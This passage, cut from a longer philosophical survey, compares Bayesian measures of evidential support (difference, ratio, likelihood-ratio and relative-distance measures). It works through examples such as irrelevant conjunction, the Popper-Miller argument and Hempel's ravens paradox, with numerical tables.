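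D, L and the relative distance measure, Z, meet this condition. Z is the rise in probability divided by the largest possible rise, or the fall divided by the largest possible fall. R does not meet the condition, because adding a c that is independent in this way multiplies both the prior and the posterior of h by P(c), which leaves their ratio the same. In the table's example, h has a prior of 0.2 and c is independent with a probability of 0.5. The supporting evidence multiplies the probability of h by 2.5, and the opposing evidence halves it.

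| Measure | Supporting evidence: h | Supporting evidence: h and c | Opposing evidence: h | Opposing evidence: h and c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R (decibans) | 4.0 | 4.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| L (decibans) | 6.0 | 4.8 | −3.5 | −3.2 |
| Z | 0.38 | 0.17 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The last two columns also raise a difficulty for D and L. On either measure, unfavourable evidence counts less against a theory once an irrelevant claim about life on Mars is added to it. Vincenzo Crupi and Katya Tentori pointed this out in 2010 and argued for Z, on which the addition reduces the support from favourable evidence but does not make unfavourable evidence count less. On R, too, the addition does not make unfavourable evidence count less, so anyone who rejects R because of irrelevant conjunctions has a similar reason to reject D and L.

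A defender of R can also say that the lower standing of "h and c" already shows in its firmness. Its posterior in the example is 0.25, against 0.5 for h alone, but it was also half as probable as h before the evidence. The evidence left that ratio unchanged, so perhaps it should not count as having supported h more. This answer is coherent, but R still does not reflect the fact that testing one part of a theory leaves the rest untested, as Popper and Good both wanted a measure of corroboration to do.

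### Symmetry and proof

Both forms of R equal log[P(h and e)/(P(h) × P(e))], so the support that e gives h always equals the support that h gives e. Suppose someone draws a card from a full pack. Learning that it is the ace of spades proves that it is black, whereas learning that it is black leaves 26 possible cards. Yet each fact doubles the probability of the other, so R is 3.0 decibans in both directions. Measured by L, "ace of spades" gives infinite support to "black", but "black" gives only 3.1 decibans to "ace of spades".

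Anyone who follows Carnap in treating confirmation as partial entailment will find this symmetry unacceptable, because entailment is not symmetric. A defender of R can answer that it measures how closely two statements are connected, so it should be symmetric. But then "e supports h" no longer means what Carnap intended, or what a detective means by saying that a fingerprint supports a suspect's guilt.

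R also gives no fixed score for proof. If e entails h, P(h|e) is 1 and R is −log P(h), which depends on the prior. Proving a hypothesis that was 50% probable gives a score of 3 decibans. Raising the probability of another from 0.001 to 0.1 gives 20, although it is still probably false. Proof does give any one hypothesis its highest possible score, so the objection concerns comparisons between hypotheses. The maximum of Popper's C also depends on the prior, since it is 1 − P(h), and he thought that more informative hypotheses should be able to score higher.

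That defence fails where R gives proof and mere support the same score. The statement "it is raining" entails itself, so if it is the evidence e, it proves the hypothesis that it is raining, and R is −log P(e). The hypothesis "it is raining and there is life on Mars" also entails e, so it gets the same score, even though e does not prove it. Even someone who doubts the other objections might hesitate to accept R because of this one.

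A related objection concerns negations. Crupi, Festa and Buttasi (2010), in *Towards a Grammar of Bayesian Confirmation*, discuss the condition that the more strongly e supports h, the more strongly it should count against not-h. R violates this condition in the office example. It gives "accounts" and "sales" the same score, 3.0 decibans, but gives "not accounts" −0.5 and "not sales" −4.8.

### Support as information

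R looks most natural as a measure of information. On one standard scale, the information in h is −log P(h), so improbable statements contain more. Once e is known, the information that h would still add is −log P(h|e). Subtracting gives

−log P(h) − [−log P(h|e)] = log[P(h|e)/P(h)] = R.

R is therefore the amount of h's information that e has already supplied. This reading explains its odd features. If e entails h, e has supplied all the information in h, so R is small when h contains little information. R is symmetric because the information that two statements share is the same whichever comes first.

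Milne later developed the connection between information and probability. In *Probability as a Measure of Information Added*, Milne (2012) starts by comparing how much information different statements add to what we already know, and derives probability as a rescaled measure of that information. In *Information, Confirmation, and Conditionals*, Milne (2014) applies the idea to evidence. A statement adds more information when it rules out a greater proportion of the possibilities still open. Evidence e favours h if, once we know e, h rules out a smaller proportion of the remaining possibilities than it did before.

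In the office example, "the thief is in accounts" at first rules out nine of the ten people. Once we know that the thief is in accounts or sales, it rules out four of the remaining five. The proportion has fallen from 0.9 to 0.8, so the evidence favours the hypothesis. For "the thief is in sales", the proportion falls much further, from 0.6 to 0.2.

But this does not single out R. Milne notes two common scales for information, −log P and 1 − P. Subtracting on the logarithmic scale gives R, and both hypotheses score the same. Subtracting on the other scale gives [1 − P(h)] − [1 − P(h|e)], which is D, and "sales" scores four times as much as "accounts". In the 2014 paper, Milne requires only that confirmation increase with the information h adds to b and decrease with the information h adds to b and e together. R, D, L and Z all meet this requirement.

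Others disagree about whether information can settle the question. Crupi and Tentori (2014), in *State of the field*, survey the links between information and confirmation and find it fruitful to study the two together. Howson (2016), in *Does information inform confirmation?*, replies that one of the two scales of information leads to a popular measure of confirmation but is a defective measure of information, while the other is an acceptable measure of information but leads to a defective measure of confirmation.

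Milne seems to have moved away from his 1996 claim. In September 2010 he gave a talk, *Measuring Confirmation*, at a workshop in Konstanz. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this talk for comparison with the 1996 article where it reports some consensus that there are compelling objections to R. It then leaves R out and continues with D, L and Z, though it notes that R suits likelihoodists, who want to measure evidence by likelihoods alone.

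## On what grounds can one choose among the measures?

Milne's proof excludes L by assuming a premise that L violates, and Huber's version excludes R in the same way. Choosing between the measures therefore requires a reason to prefer one premise to another. Philosophers have looked for such reasons in examples, in the analogy with deductive logic, and in the purpose of the measures.

The main candidates are D, R, L and Z, the relative distance measure. Z divides a rise in the probability of h by 1 − P(h), the largest possible rise, and a fall by P(h), the largest possible fall. Crupi and colleagues trace Z to Nicholas Rescher in 1958 and to Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan's 1975 model of medical reasoning.

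Three cases show how far the four measures disagree. Case A is the disease test, with a prior of 0.01, likelihoods of 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.09 if it is false, and a posterior of 0.092. Case B has a prior of 0.5, likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2, and a posterior of 0.8. Case C has a prior of 0.9, likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.04, and a posterior of 0.994.

| Measure | Definition | Case A | Case B | Case C | Ranking |
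|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | P(h\|e) − P(h) | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.09 | B, C, A |
| R (decibans) | log[P(h\|e)/P(h)] | 9.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | A, B, C |
| L (decibans) | log[P(e\|h)/P(e\|not-h)] | 10.0 | 6.0 | 13.0 | C, A, B |
| Z (support) | [P(h\|e) − P(h)]/[1 − P(h)] | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.94 | C, B, A |

D is highest for case B, where the probability rises by the largest amount, and R is highest for case A, where it rises by the largest factor. L is highest for case C because that case has the highest Bayes factor. Z is also highest for case C, where the evidence removes 94% of the remaining doubt, but it ranks the other two cases in the opposite order from L.

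The measures disagree because the three hypotheses have different priors. For a single hypothesis with a fixed prior, all four measures rank pieces of evidence by the resulting posterior, so they always agree about which of two test results supports a given diagnosis more.

Some other proposals do not even guarantee this. David Christensen suggested P(h|e) − P(h|not-e), Robert Nozick P(e|h) − P(e|not-h), and Halina Mortimer P(e|h) − P(e). In case B these give 0.60, 0.60 and 0.30. Suppose we also learn that an unrelated fair coin landed heads, and add this to the evidence. The posterior is still 0.8, and D, R, L and Z do not change, but the three scores drop to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.15. This is a serious fault in measures of how far evidence raises a probability, although Christensen's can be defended as a measure of something else.

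### Judging by examples

Crupi and colleagues compare the choice between D and R to a dispute from the 1620s. A horse was worth 100 crowns, and one person had valued it at 10 and another at 1,000. The priest Tolomeo Nozzolini thought the higher estimate was worse because it was off by 900 crowns and the lower one by only 90. Galileo thought the two were equally bad, since each was wrong by a factor of ten. D measures distance as a difference, as Nozzolini did, while R measures it as a ratio, as Galileo did.

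Both the difference measure, D, and the ratio measure, R, have examples in their favour. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that a rise in probability from 0.1 to 0.9 is surely larger than one from 0.0001 to 0.001, but R ranks the second higher. Roberto Festa replied by comparing a rise from 0.000001 to 0.1 with one from 0.7 to 0.8. D gives them practically the same score, although the first turns a negligible possibility into a real one.

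George Schlesinger used a similar pair of cases against D. In one, an inspection reveals that a type of aircraft has a 1 in 100 chance of crashing on a flight, not 1 in a billion as people had believed. In the other, bad weather raises a soldier's chance of dying on a glider mission from 26% to 27%. Schlesinger thought the inspection supported a crash much more strongly than the weather supported a death. In *Confirmation, increase in probability, and partial discrimination*, Roche adds a third case, in which extremely dangerous weather raises a soldier's chance of dying from 1% to 99%.

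| Case | D | P(h\|e)/P(h) | Bayes factor | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft: 1 in a billion to 1% | 0.01 | 10 million | 10.1 million | 0.01 |
| Glider: 26% to 27% | 0.01 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 0.014 |
| Soldier: 1% to 99% | 0.98 | 99 | 9,801 | 0.99 |

Schlesinger's comparison favours R and L over D and Z. Roche's comparison favours D and Z, because R and L both rank the aircraft far above the soldier, even though the soldier's death has gone from unlikely to almost certain.

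These stories may also lead us to confuse support with alarm. A 1% chance of a crash would ground an airliner, so the inspection matters a great deal however much it supports the hypothesis. Roche therefore gives an example that involves no danger. A pack of 10,000 cards contains 99 diamond face cards, one heart face card and 9,900 black cards with no faces. Learning that a card has a face raises the probability of a diamond from 0.0099 to 0.99 and that of a heart from 0.0001 to 0.01. Support is equal for the two on R, but greater for the diamond on both D and L. Roche finds the latter result plausible but not decisive.

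### One principle for each measure

Another approach is to find the general principle behind each measure and judge that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several results of this kind, including those for R and L that Crupi and colleagues proved in 2013. They share two assumptions. Formality, which Sprenger also used, makes support depend only on the probabilities of h, e and their conjunction. The final probability principle makes evidence support a given hypothesis more when it leads to a higher posterior. Adding one further principle then determines how the measure ranks all cases:

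- Disjunction of alternatives gives D. If h₁ and h₂ cannot both be true, e supports "h₁ or h₂" more than it supports h₁ exactly when e raises the probability of h₂.
- The law of likelihood gives R, since it ranks hypotheses by how probable they make the evidence.
- Modularity gives L. If two pieces of evidence are independent given h, and also given not-h, each provides the same support whether or not the other is already known.

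If we then require the scores for successive pieces of evidence to add up, we get the formulas for D, R and L themselves, apart from the choice of unit.

Given the shared assumptions, no two of these principles are compatible. For example, a measure that satisfied both disjunction of alternatives and modularity would have to rank cases A, B and C both as D does and as L does.

D rests on the plausible principle that a hypothesis should gain support when it is broadened to include another one that the evidence supports, but L can violate this principle. Suppose a symptom raises the probability of a rare disease from 0.01 to 0.09 and that of a cold from 0.50 to 0.51, and that the patient cannot have both. The probability of "the disease or a cold" then rises from 0.51 to 0.60. D gives this broader hypothesis slightly more support than the rare disease alone (0.09 against 0.08), while L gives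 it much less (1.6 decibans against 9.9). A doctor could reasonably prefer L here, because the symptom is strong evidence for the rare disease but weak evidence that the patient has one of the two conditions. Someone who thinks of support as an amount of probability gained will prefer D.

The law of likelihood requires "sales" and "accounts" to tie in the office example. Crupi and colleagues prove that no measure can satisfy both this law and the condition on negations that R violates, so the objection that R violates this condition is also an objection to the law.

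Modularity is convincing when the aim is to assess a test. The three independent positive results for the disease score 10 decibans each on L, but 9.6, 7.4 and 2.6 on R. The laboratory used the same procedure each time, so it seems odd to score the results differently. But the second result changed the woman's outlook far more than the first, and a modular measure does not reflect such changes.

So each principle is another way of stating what makes its measure attractive. This makes the assumptions easier to examine, but someone undecided between D and L may well be undecided between their principles too.

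Axioms can also concern the probabilities that go into the measures. *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025) defends Laplace's principle of indifference, which gives all possibilities equal probability. With infinitely many possibilities this normally fails, because equal probabilities add up to either zero or infinity. The proposed solution uses hyperrational numbers, which include infinitesimals, so that infinitely many equal probabilities can add up to one. If it works, it supplies values for P(h) and P(e), but D, R, L and Z can all use those values, so it does not help to choose among them.

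### Symmetries of support

Ellery Eells and Branden Fitelson proposed in 2002 to judge measures by their symmetries. Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007), in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, discuss their argument with examples from an ordinary pack of cards, in which 12 of the 52 cards are face cards. Four possible symmetries are at issue:

- Evidence symmetry: e supports h as much as not-e counts against h. A jack proves that the card is a face card, but learning that it is not a jack only lowers the probability of a face card from 0.23 to 0.17.
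- Commutativity: e supports h as much as h supports e. A jack proves "face card", but "face card" only raises the probability of a jack from 0.08 to 0.33.
- Total symmetry: e supports h as much as not-e supports not-h. A jack proves "face card", but "not a jack" only raises the probability of "not a face card" from 0.77 to 0.83.
- Hypothesis symmetry: e supports h as much as it counts against not-h. A jack proves "face card" and refutes "not a face card".

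Eells and Fitelson accept hypothesis symmetry and reject the other three. This excludes R, because it is commutative and violates hypothesis symmetry. It also excludes the measures of Christensen, Nozick and Mortimer, because they have evidence symmetry. D, L and Z pass.

The examples are persuasive because they compare proof with something weaker. They show that an acceptable measure must not have certain symmetries in every case, but they leave much open about how it should treat evidence that falls short of proof.

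### Support as partial entailment

Crupi and colleagues use deductive logic to narrow the field further. They first require every proof to score higher than any evidence short of proof, and every refutation to score lower than any evidence short of refutation. D fails this test because it gives 0.30 to case B, where the posterior is 0.8, but only 0.10 to evidence that proves a hypothesis with a prior of 0.9.

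Only one of the eight measures they collected from the literature, L, passed. They then divided each of the other seven by the score it would give to a proof of the same hypothesis, or to a refutation if the evidence was unfavourable. All seven became Z. For example, D is 1 − P(h) for a proof, and D divided by 1 − P(h) is Z. The ratio minus one, [P(h|e) − P(h)]/P(h), is [1 − P(h)]/P(h) for a proof, and dividing the first expression by the second also gives Z.

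L and Z both pass this test, so Crupi and colleagues add another. They argue that support should have the same symmetries as entailment, and counter-support the same symmetries as refutation. Refutation works in both directions, since an ace cannot be a face card and a face card cannot be an ace. Entailment does not, but it can be contraposed. If "jack" entails "face card", then "not a face card" entails "not a jack".

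Extended to evidence short of proof, this means that if e counts against h, h must count against e to the same degree, and if e supports h, not-h must support not-e to the same degree. Crupi and Tentori proved in 2013 that, given Formality and the final probability principle, a measure meets both conditions if and only if it ranks cases in the same order as Z.

To support the condition on unfavourable evidence, Crupi and colleagues imagine two machines that examine the same card. One reports whether it is an ace and the other whether it is a face card, and each is right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, the report "ace" lowers the probability of the report "face card" from 0.258 to 0.137, and "face card" lowers the probability of "ace" from 0.119 to 0.063. Z is −0.47 in both directions, while D gives −0.12 and −0.06, and L gives −3.4 and −3.0 decibans. Crupi and colleagues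 see no reason for the two directions to differ, since the reports are almost incompatible.

Contraposition is harder to accept for evidence short of proof. In the disease test, it requires a positive result to support "she is ill" exactly as much as the fact that she is healthy would support "she will test negative". Z scores both at 0.083, while L scores the positive result at 10 decibans and the fact that she is healthy at only 0.4. L's scores are easy to defend, because a positive result is ten times as probable for an ill woman as for a healthy one, whereas learning that a woman is healthy raises the probability of a negative result only from 0.902 to 0.91.

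L also respects contraposition when e entails h, because both scores are then infinite. A measure can therefore agree with logic when e proves or refutes h without having the symmetries of entailment in intermediate cases. The argument for Z depends on wanting those symmetries in the intermediate cases too, as someone who shares Carnap's idea of partial entailment might.

### Whether differences in support have a meaning

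The symmetries and axioms mostly concern rankings, but we may also want to say that one hypothesis received much more support than another. Rankings don't show how large the differences are. For that we need a scale like a thermometer's, on which the gap between 10° and 20° is the same size as the gap between 20° and 30°. Olav Vassend's *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity* (2014) argues that L is the only measure of confirmation that could provide such a scale.

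Vassend starts from the fact that probabilities are imprecise. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 75% must admit that 74% or 76% would have been just as reasonable. If such a small variation changed the score greatly for some hypotheses and hardly at all for others, the same difference in score would be more trustworthy in some cases than in others. He therefore requires small variations in the prior to have the same effect on the score wherever they occur, and likewise for small variations in the posterior.

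The result depends on what counts as an equally small variation. Adding 0.05 is a small change to a probability of 0.5 but a huge one to 0.00001. Changing every probability by the same percentage avoids this problem, but a 10% change is 0.001 for a hypothesis at 0.01 and 0.099 for its negation at 0.99. The two changes should be equal, because changing confidence in h changes confidence in not-h by the same amount. Vassend makes the variation in a probability x proportional to x(1 − x), which is the same for h and not-h. The variance of an observed frequency is also proportional to x(1 − x).

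Let x be the prior and y the posterior. As the variations shrink, the requirement makes the score change with y at the rate k/[y(1 − y)], where k is a constant. Adding up these changes gives k log[y/(1 − y)], the log odds. The prior contributes a similar term with the opposite sign, because the score must be zero when x and y are equal. Hence

score = k{log[y/(1 − y)] − log[x/(1 − x)]},

which is L multiplied by a constant.

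Vassend notes that variations of a fixed amount would have led to D, and variations of a fixed percentage to R. He counts this against both measures, since they rely on poor models of variation. It also means that choosing a model of variation amounts to choosing a measure.

Even L does not quite meet the literal requirement. A variation of 0.1 × x(1 − x) changes the log odds by 0.43 decibans when x is 0.5 and by 0.41 when x is 0.01. The effects become equal only as the variation shrinks to zero. Defining a small variation as one that multiplies the odds by a fixed factor would make the effects exactly equal, but it would come close to assuming that support is a difference in log odds.

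Vassend's conclusion is also conditional. If any measure has meaningful differences, it is L, but he does not claim to have shown whether any measure does.

### Objections to L and Z

In 2009 José Zalabardo argued for L by comparing symptoms. Suppose wheezing is as common among people with asthma as weight loss is among people with lung cancer, but wheezing is rarer among people without asthma than weight loss is among people without lung cancer. Zalabardo thought wheezing must then support a diagnosis of asthma more strongly than weight loss supports a diagnosis of lung cancer. L always gives this result, but D and R may not.

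Roche offers a counterexample in which two hypotheses each make their evidence certain. The first hypothesis rises in probability from 0.99 to almost 1, and its evidence has a probability of 0.000005 if the hypothesis is false. The second rises from about 0.05 to almost 1, and its evidence has a probability of 0.00001 if the hypothesis is false. The Bayes factors are 200,000 and 100,000, so L assigns more support to the hypothesis that was already nearly certain. This looks wrong if support is an increase in probability.

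David Glass and Mark McCartney tried to avoid this kind of trouble by weakening Zalabardo's condition. Their version applies only when two hypotheses give the same evidence the same probability. It requires that the hypothesis with more support be the one whose falsehood would make the evidence less probable. This still excludes R, which gives both hypotheses the same score. Roche points out in *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure* that the condition needs an exception for evidence that refutes both hypotheses, since L then gives each a score of minus infinity.

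Roche's main objection is that L does not measure increase in probability on any natural reading. One can measure the increase from P(h) or from P(h|not-e), either as the absolute distance to P(h|e) or as a fraction of the distance to certainty. L does not match the absolute distance because it is infinite whenever e proves h, whether h started at 0.01 or at 0.99. Nor does it match the relative distance. A rise from 0.01 to 0.99 has a Bayes factor of 9,801, but a rise from about 0.0000004 to 0.01 has a Bayes factor of about 23,600, even though h remains very improbable. Starting from P(h|not-e) does not help, since two cases can have the same P(h|e) and the same P(h|not-e) but different values of L.

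Roche's readings all measure distance in probabilities, however. On a scale of log odds, L is the distance from prior to posterior. The objection shows that L is a poor measure of how many percentage points the evidence has added or how much doubt it has removed, but Good never meant L to measure either. Roche himself suggests that L measures how well evidence discriminates between h and not-h. For example, a perfect test for a disease is positive whenever the disease is present and only then. L increases as a test approaches this ideal, however rare the disease is.

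Z has a weakness when the evidence is unfavourable, because it then equals P(h|e)/P(h) − 1 and so ranks cases as R does. Suppose the thief in the office used the back door, which has a probability of 0.2 if the thief works in accounts or sales and 0.8 if the thief works elsewhere. "Accounts" falls from 0.1 to 0.04 and "sales" from 0.4 to 0.16, so Z is −0.6 for both. L is −4.3 decibans for "accounts" and −5.4 for "sales", because the thief would be more likely to use the back door if "sales" were false than if "accounts" were. Glass and McCartney reject Z because it violates their condition in cases like this, although it meets the condition when the evidence is favourable.

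In *Irrelevant Conjunction*, Crupi and Tentori (2010) argued for Z because it has an advantage with irrelevant conjunctions, and that advantage comes from the same feature. Adding an irrelevant claim to a hypothesis lowers its prior and posterior by the same factor, which cancels out of Z when the evidence is unfavourable. The same cancellation gives "accounts" and "sales" equal scores in the office example, so anyone who accepts the argument from irrelevant conjunctions has to accept that tie as well.

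Z also has trouble with mixed evidence. If one clue raises a probability from 0.5 to 0.75 and another lowers it back to 0.5, Z gives +0.50 and −0.33, which do not cancel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that measures of this family can be additive only when the pieces of evidence all point the same way. It cites work published in 2021 by Igor Douven and Fitelson for further limitations. Fitelson, who favours L, presents what he considers a serious problem in *A Problem for Confirmation Measure Z* (2021).

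### Pluralism and scepticism

Hájek and Joyce describe three reactions to this variety of measures. One can look for conditions that single out the right measure, as Milne did. One can give up on that and accept only claims about support that hold on every reasonable measure. Or one can deny that the measures compete, which is Joyce's own view.

Hájek and Joyce give the example of Ellen, a randomly chosen citizen of a town with 990 Baptists, 2 Catholics and 8 Buddhists. The hypothesis is that she is not a Buddhist. Learning either that she is a Baptist or that she is a Catholic proves it, raising its probability from 0.992 to 1, so D, R, L and Z each have the same value in both cases. Christensen's measure, P(h|e) − P(h|not-e), is 0.8 for "Baptist" and 0.008 for "Catholic". The values differ because Ellen would probably be a Buddhist if she were not a Baptist, whereas learning that she is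 not a Catholic would barely change the probability of the hypothesis.

Hájek and Joyce distinguish incremental from probative support. Incremental support is how much the evidence e adds to the case for h, and probative support is how much that case depends on whether e is true. Because these are different quantities, a measure of one can differ from a measure of the other without conflict.

They also use probative support to address the problem of old evidence. Einstein already knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit when he found that general relativity entailed it. Suppose P(e) is 0.99 and P(h|e) is 0.6. Since h entails e, P(h|not-e) is zero and P(h) is 0.594. D is then only 0.006, but Christensen's measure is 0.6.

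This solution has two drawbacks. When a theory entails the evidence, P(h|not-e) is zero, so Christensen's measure equals P(h|e), the theory's firmness. Mercury's orbit would therefore receive almost the same score as any other well-known fact that the theory entails, however trivial. Also, if Einstein was completely certain of e, P(not-e) was zero, so the usual formula leaves P(h|not-e) undefined.

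Pluralism works better for the main measures. Roche accepts both increase in probability and discrimination as legitimate senses of confirmation, and sees no need to choose between D or R on one side and L on the other. A laboratory comparing tests for different diseases has reason to use L, while a patient who wants to know how much her risk has risen has reason to use D. Researchers can also use computer simulations to test how well measures serve a purpose, such as tracking evidence's ability to indicate the truth, and some measures do markedly better than others. But pluralism does not make every measure useful. Anyone who proposes a measure still has to say which question it answers, and anyone who reports strong support has to say in which sense it is strong.

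According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the number of rival measures led the philosophers Colin Howson, Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng to doubt or dismiss the prospects for a quantitative theory of confirmation. Their doubts are reasonable if such a theory has to produce a single number for how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis.

D, R, L and Z agree on whether evidence supports a hypothesis, and on which of two pieces of evidence supports it more. They also agree that when a hypothesis entails two results, the less expected one would support it more. A sceptic who accepts only the verdicts they share gives up many comparisons between hypotheses with different priors, such as whether a fossil supports a theory of evolution more than an eclipse supports a theory of gravity.

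## Does the choice of measure change any philosophical argument?

The choice of measure matters most if some conclusion depends on it. In 1999 Branden Fitelson examined seven well-known arguments about evidence and found that each is valid under some measures and invalid under others. He called this the problem of measure sensitivity. He compared D, R, L and another measure from Carnap's 1962 edition, P(h and e) − P(h) × P(e), which equals D multiplied by P(e). The table lists the claims the arguments rely on.

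| Topic | Claim | D | R | L | Carnap's other measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant conjunction (Rosenkrantz) | If h entails e, adding c to h multiplies the support by P(c\|h) | holds | fails | fails | holds |
| Irrelevant conjunction (Earman) | If h entails e, adding an irrelevant claim to h lowers the support | holds | fails | holds | holds |
| Goodman's predicates (Sober) | If two hypotheses entail e, the one with the higher prior gets more support | holds | fails | holds | holds |
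| Ravens and varied evidence (Horwich) | Evidence that gives h a higher posterior supports h more | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| Popper and Miller (Gillies's version) | Support for "h or e" and for "h or not-e" adds up to the support for h | holds | fails | fails | holds |

The choice of measure matters in Goodman's marble example, where "all the marbles are red" and "all the marbles are S" both entail that the 99 marbles drawn so far are red. Someone who finds the hypothesis about red more plausible beforehand can use D or L to argue that the draws support it more. Under R, the draws support both hypotheses equally.

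All the claims hold for D, but Fitelson did not declare it the right measure, because he had found no compelling reason to prefer D to L.

Brössel, in *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux* (2013), extends the comparison to nine measures and adds two demands. The first is that proof should always get the highest possible score and refutation the lowest. The second, from Huber, is that a more informative hypothesis should score higher than a less informative one whenever their posterior probabilities are close enough. Huber wanted confirmation to lead scientists to the most informative true theory.

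D and R meet Huber's condition, but the score they give to proof is not fixed. L and Z violate the condition but give every proof the same score. Suppose that evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.1 to 0.999 and that of another from 0.9 to 0.9999999. The posteriors differ by less than 0.001 and the first hypothesis was far more informative, yet L gives it 40 decibans and the second 60.

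No measure can meet both demands. If e proves two hypotheses with priors of 0.1 and 0.9, one demand requires equal scores and the other requires a higher score for the hypothesis with the prior of 0.1, because it is more informative. Good's and Popper's measures differ in the same way over the lottery tickets. Brössel concludes that anyone who wants a single measure must give up one of the arguments. He finds pluralism attractive, but asks pluralists to show that we need more than one measure and to say which ones.

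### Popper and Miller on induction

In *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, Popper and Miller (1983) used D to argue that evidence never gives inductive support. Suppose h is "the die shows a six" and e is "the die shows an even number". Learning e raises the probability of h from 1/6 to 1/3.

Any hypothesis h is equivalent to the conjunction of "h or e" and "h or not-e". In this case these are "even" and "six or odd". Between them the two statements cover every possibility, and they overlap only where h is true, so

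P(h or e) + P(h or not-e) = 1 + P(h).

The same equation holds after we learn e, with each probability conditional on e. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the two values of D add up to D for h. They are

D(h or e, e) = 1 − P(h or e)

D(h or not-e, e) = −[1 − P(e)] × [1 − P(h|e)].

The second value can never be positive. For the die, the probability of "even" rises by 1/2 and that of "six or odd" falls by 1/3, so the probability of "six" rises by 1/6. Popper and Miller described "h or not-e" as everything in h that goes beyond e. Since e entails "h or e" and never supports "h or not-e", they concluded that all probabilistic support is purely deductive, a result they called "completely devastating to the inductive interpretation of probability".

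Under the other main measures, the support for "even" and the support for "six or odd" do not add up to the support for "six". R gives "even" 3.0 decibans, "six or odd" −3.0 and "six" 3.0. L gives infinity, −6.0 and 4.0, respectively. This undermines Donald Gillies's version of the argument, which treats the support for h as the sum of a deductive amount and an inductive one.

But changing the measure does not refute every version of the Popper-Miller argument. Learning e lowers the probability of "h or not-e", so every measure of increase in firmness gives it a negative score. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* points out that Popper and Miller can reach their conclusion from this fact alone, without the addition, if "h or not-e" is the part of h that goes beyond e.

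Most critics therefore attacked the choice of parts. *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (2022) notes that D also adds up when h is divided in other ways. For the die, each row below gives two statements that together amount to "six", and e entails the one on the left.

| Entailed by "even" | Remaining part of "six" | D for the entailed part | D for the remaining part |
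|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Six or odd | +1/2 | −1/3 |
| Not three or five | Three, five or six | +1/3 | −1/6 |
| Not five | Five or six | +1/6 | 0 |
| Any number | Six | 0 | +1/6 |

The evidence counts against the remaining part, is irrelevant to it or supports it, depending on the split.

Popper and Miller chose "six or odd" because it is the only remaining part in the table that shares no consequences with "even", apart from tautologies. "Five or six" and "even" both entail that the die does not show a one or a three, so learning "even" establishes part of the content of "five or six". Popper and Miller wanted to remove all such overlap because they counted support that comes from it as deductive.

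Richard Jeffrey disputed Popper and Miller's description of "h or not-e" in 1984, and other critics objected that it leaves out much of what h adds to e. For example, "the die shows at least four" follows from "six" (h) but not from "even" (e) or from "six or odd" (h or not-e), yet e raises its probability from 1/2 to 2/3. According to Intellectual Mathematics, Popper and Miller accepted the facts in such examples but replied that none shows positive support without some deductive connection between the statements.

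That reply sets a standard that ordinary induction could never meet. Cussens (1996) points out in *Deduction, induction and probabilistic support* that two statements are "deductively independent" in Popper and Miller's sense only if the negation of one entails the other. By this standard, "the first toss lands heads" and "the second toss lands heads" are not independent, because both entail that at least one toss lands heads. When two statements do meet the standard, at least one of them must be true, so learning that one is true cannot raise the probability of the other, as positive inductive support would require.

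Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, accepts the split but denies that the support for "h or e" is purely deductive. In one of his examples, e raises the probability of h from 0.5 to 0.6. In the other, e lowers the probability of h from 0.7 to 0.6. D for "h or not-e" is −0.2 in both, so the whole difference in D for h comes from "h or e", for which D is 0.3 in the first example and 0.1 in the second. The logical relations are the same in both examples, and entailment has no degrees, but the size of this support depends on how probable "h or e" was beforehand. Eells takes that variable amount to be inductive.

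Good (1990), in *A Suspicious Feature of the Popper/Miller Argument*, applied the same form of argument to evidence that undermines a hypothesis, and the result seemed absurd to him. Even when e refutes h, it entails and supports "h or e", which is a "part" of h. Intellectual Mathematics finds this less strange than Good did. Evidence against Euclid's parallel postulate refutes Euclidean geometry as a whole, but the other axioms may still hold.

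J. Michael Dunn and Geoffrey Hellman divided h in the opposite way, into "h and e" or "h and not-e", and argued that all support is inductive. *On a Recent Objection to Popper and Miller's “Disproof” of Probabilistic Induction* rejects their argument because "h and e" and "h and not-e" are not parts of h. In Popper and Miller's sense, a part of h is something that h entails.

The theorem is correct, and it illustrates a general feature of increase in firmness. Evidence can support a hypothesis h while counting against one of its consequences, in this case "h or not-e". Michael Redhead made this connection in 1985, and Kemeny and Oppenheim had already made a similar point with general relativity and the bending of light. Popper and Miller add a consequence that always loses probability, but they do not show that the support for h was never inductive.

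### Black ravens and white shoes

Hempel accepted that a white shoe confirms "all ravens are black", but he had no way in his theory to count a black raven as stronger confirmation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his theory lets any object that is not a raven confirm the law, which Goodman said opened up "prospects for indoor ornithology". Bayesians usually reply that the shoe supports the law, but so little that people take the support to be zero.

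Suppose there are a million objects, of which 100 are ravens and 900,000 are not black. Either all the ravens are black, or ten of them are not. Someone picks an object at random.

| Object picked | Chance if the law is true | Chance if the law is false | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black raven | 100 in a million | 90 in a million | 1.11 |
| Non-black object that is not a raven | 900,000 in a million | 899,990 in a million | 1.00001 |

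The black raven provides about 9,500 times as many decibans as the shoe. D, R and Z also rank the raven higher, because the hypothesis is the same in both cases and the raven gives it a higher posterior.

Carnap's other measure, Nozick's and Mortimer's all give the two objects exactly the same score. Each object is 10 in a million more probable if the law is true, and for a given prior these three measures depend only on that difference. The scores don't reflect that 10 in a million is a large share of the chance of picking a black raven and a tiny share of the chance of picking a shoe. This is a good reason to reject the three as measures of increase in firmness, but it does not help to choose between D, R, L and Z.

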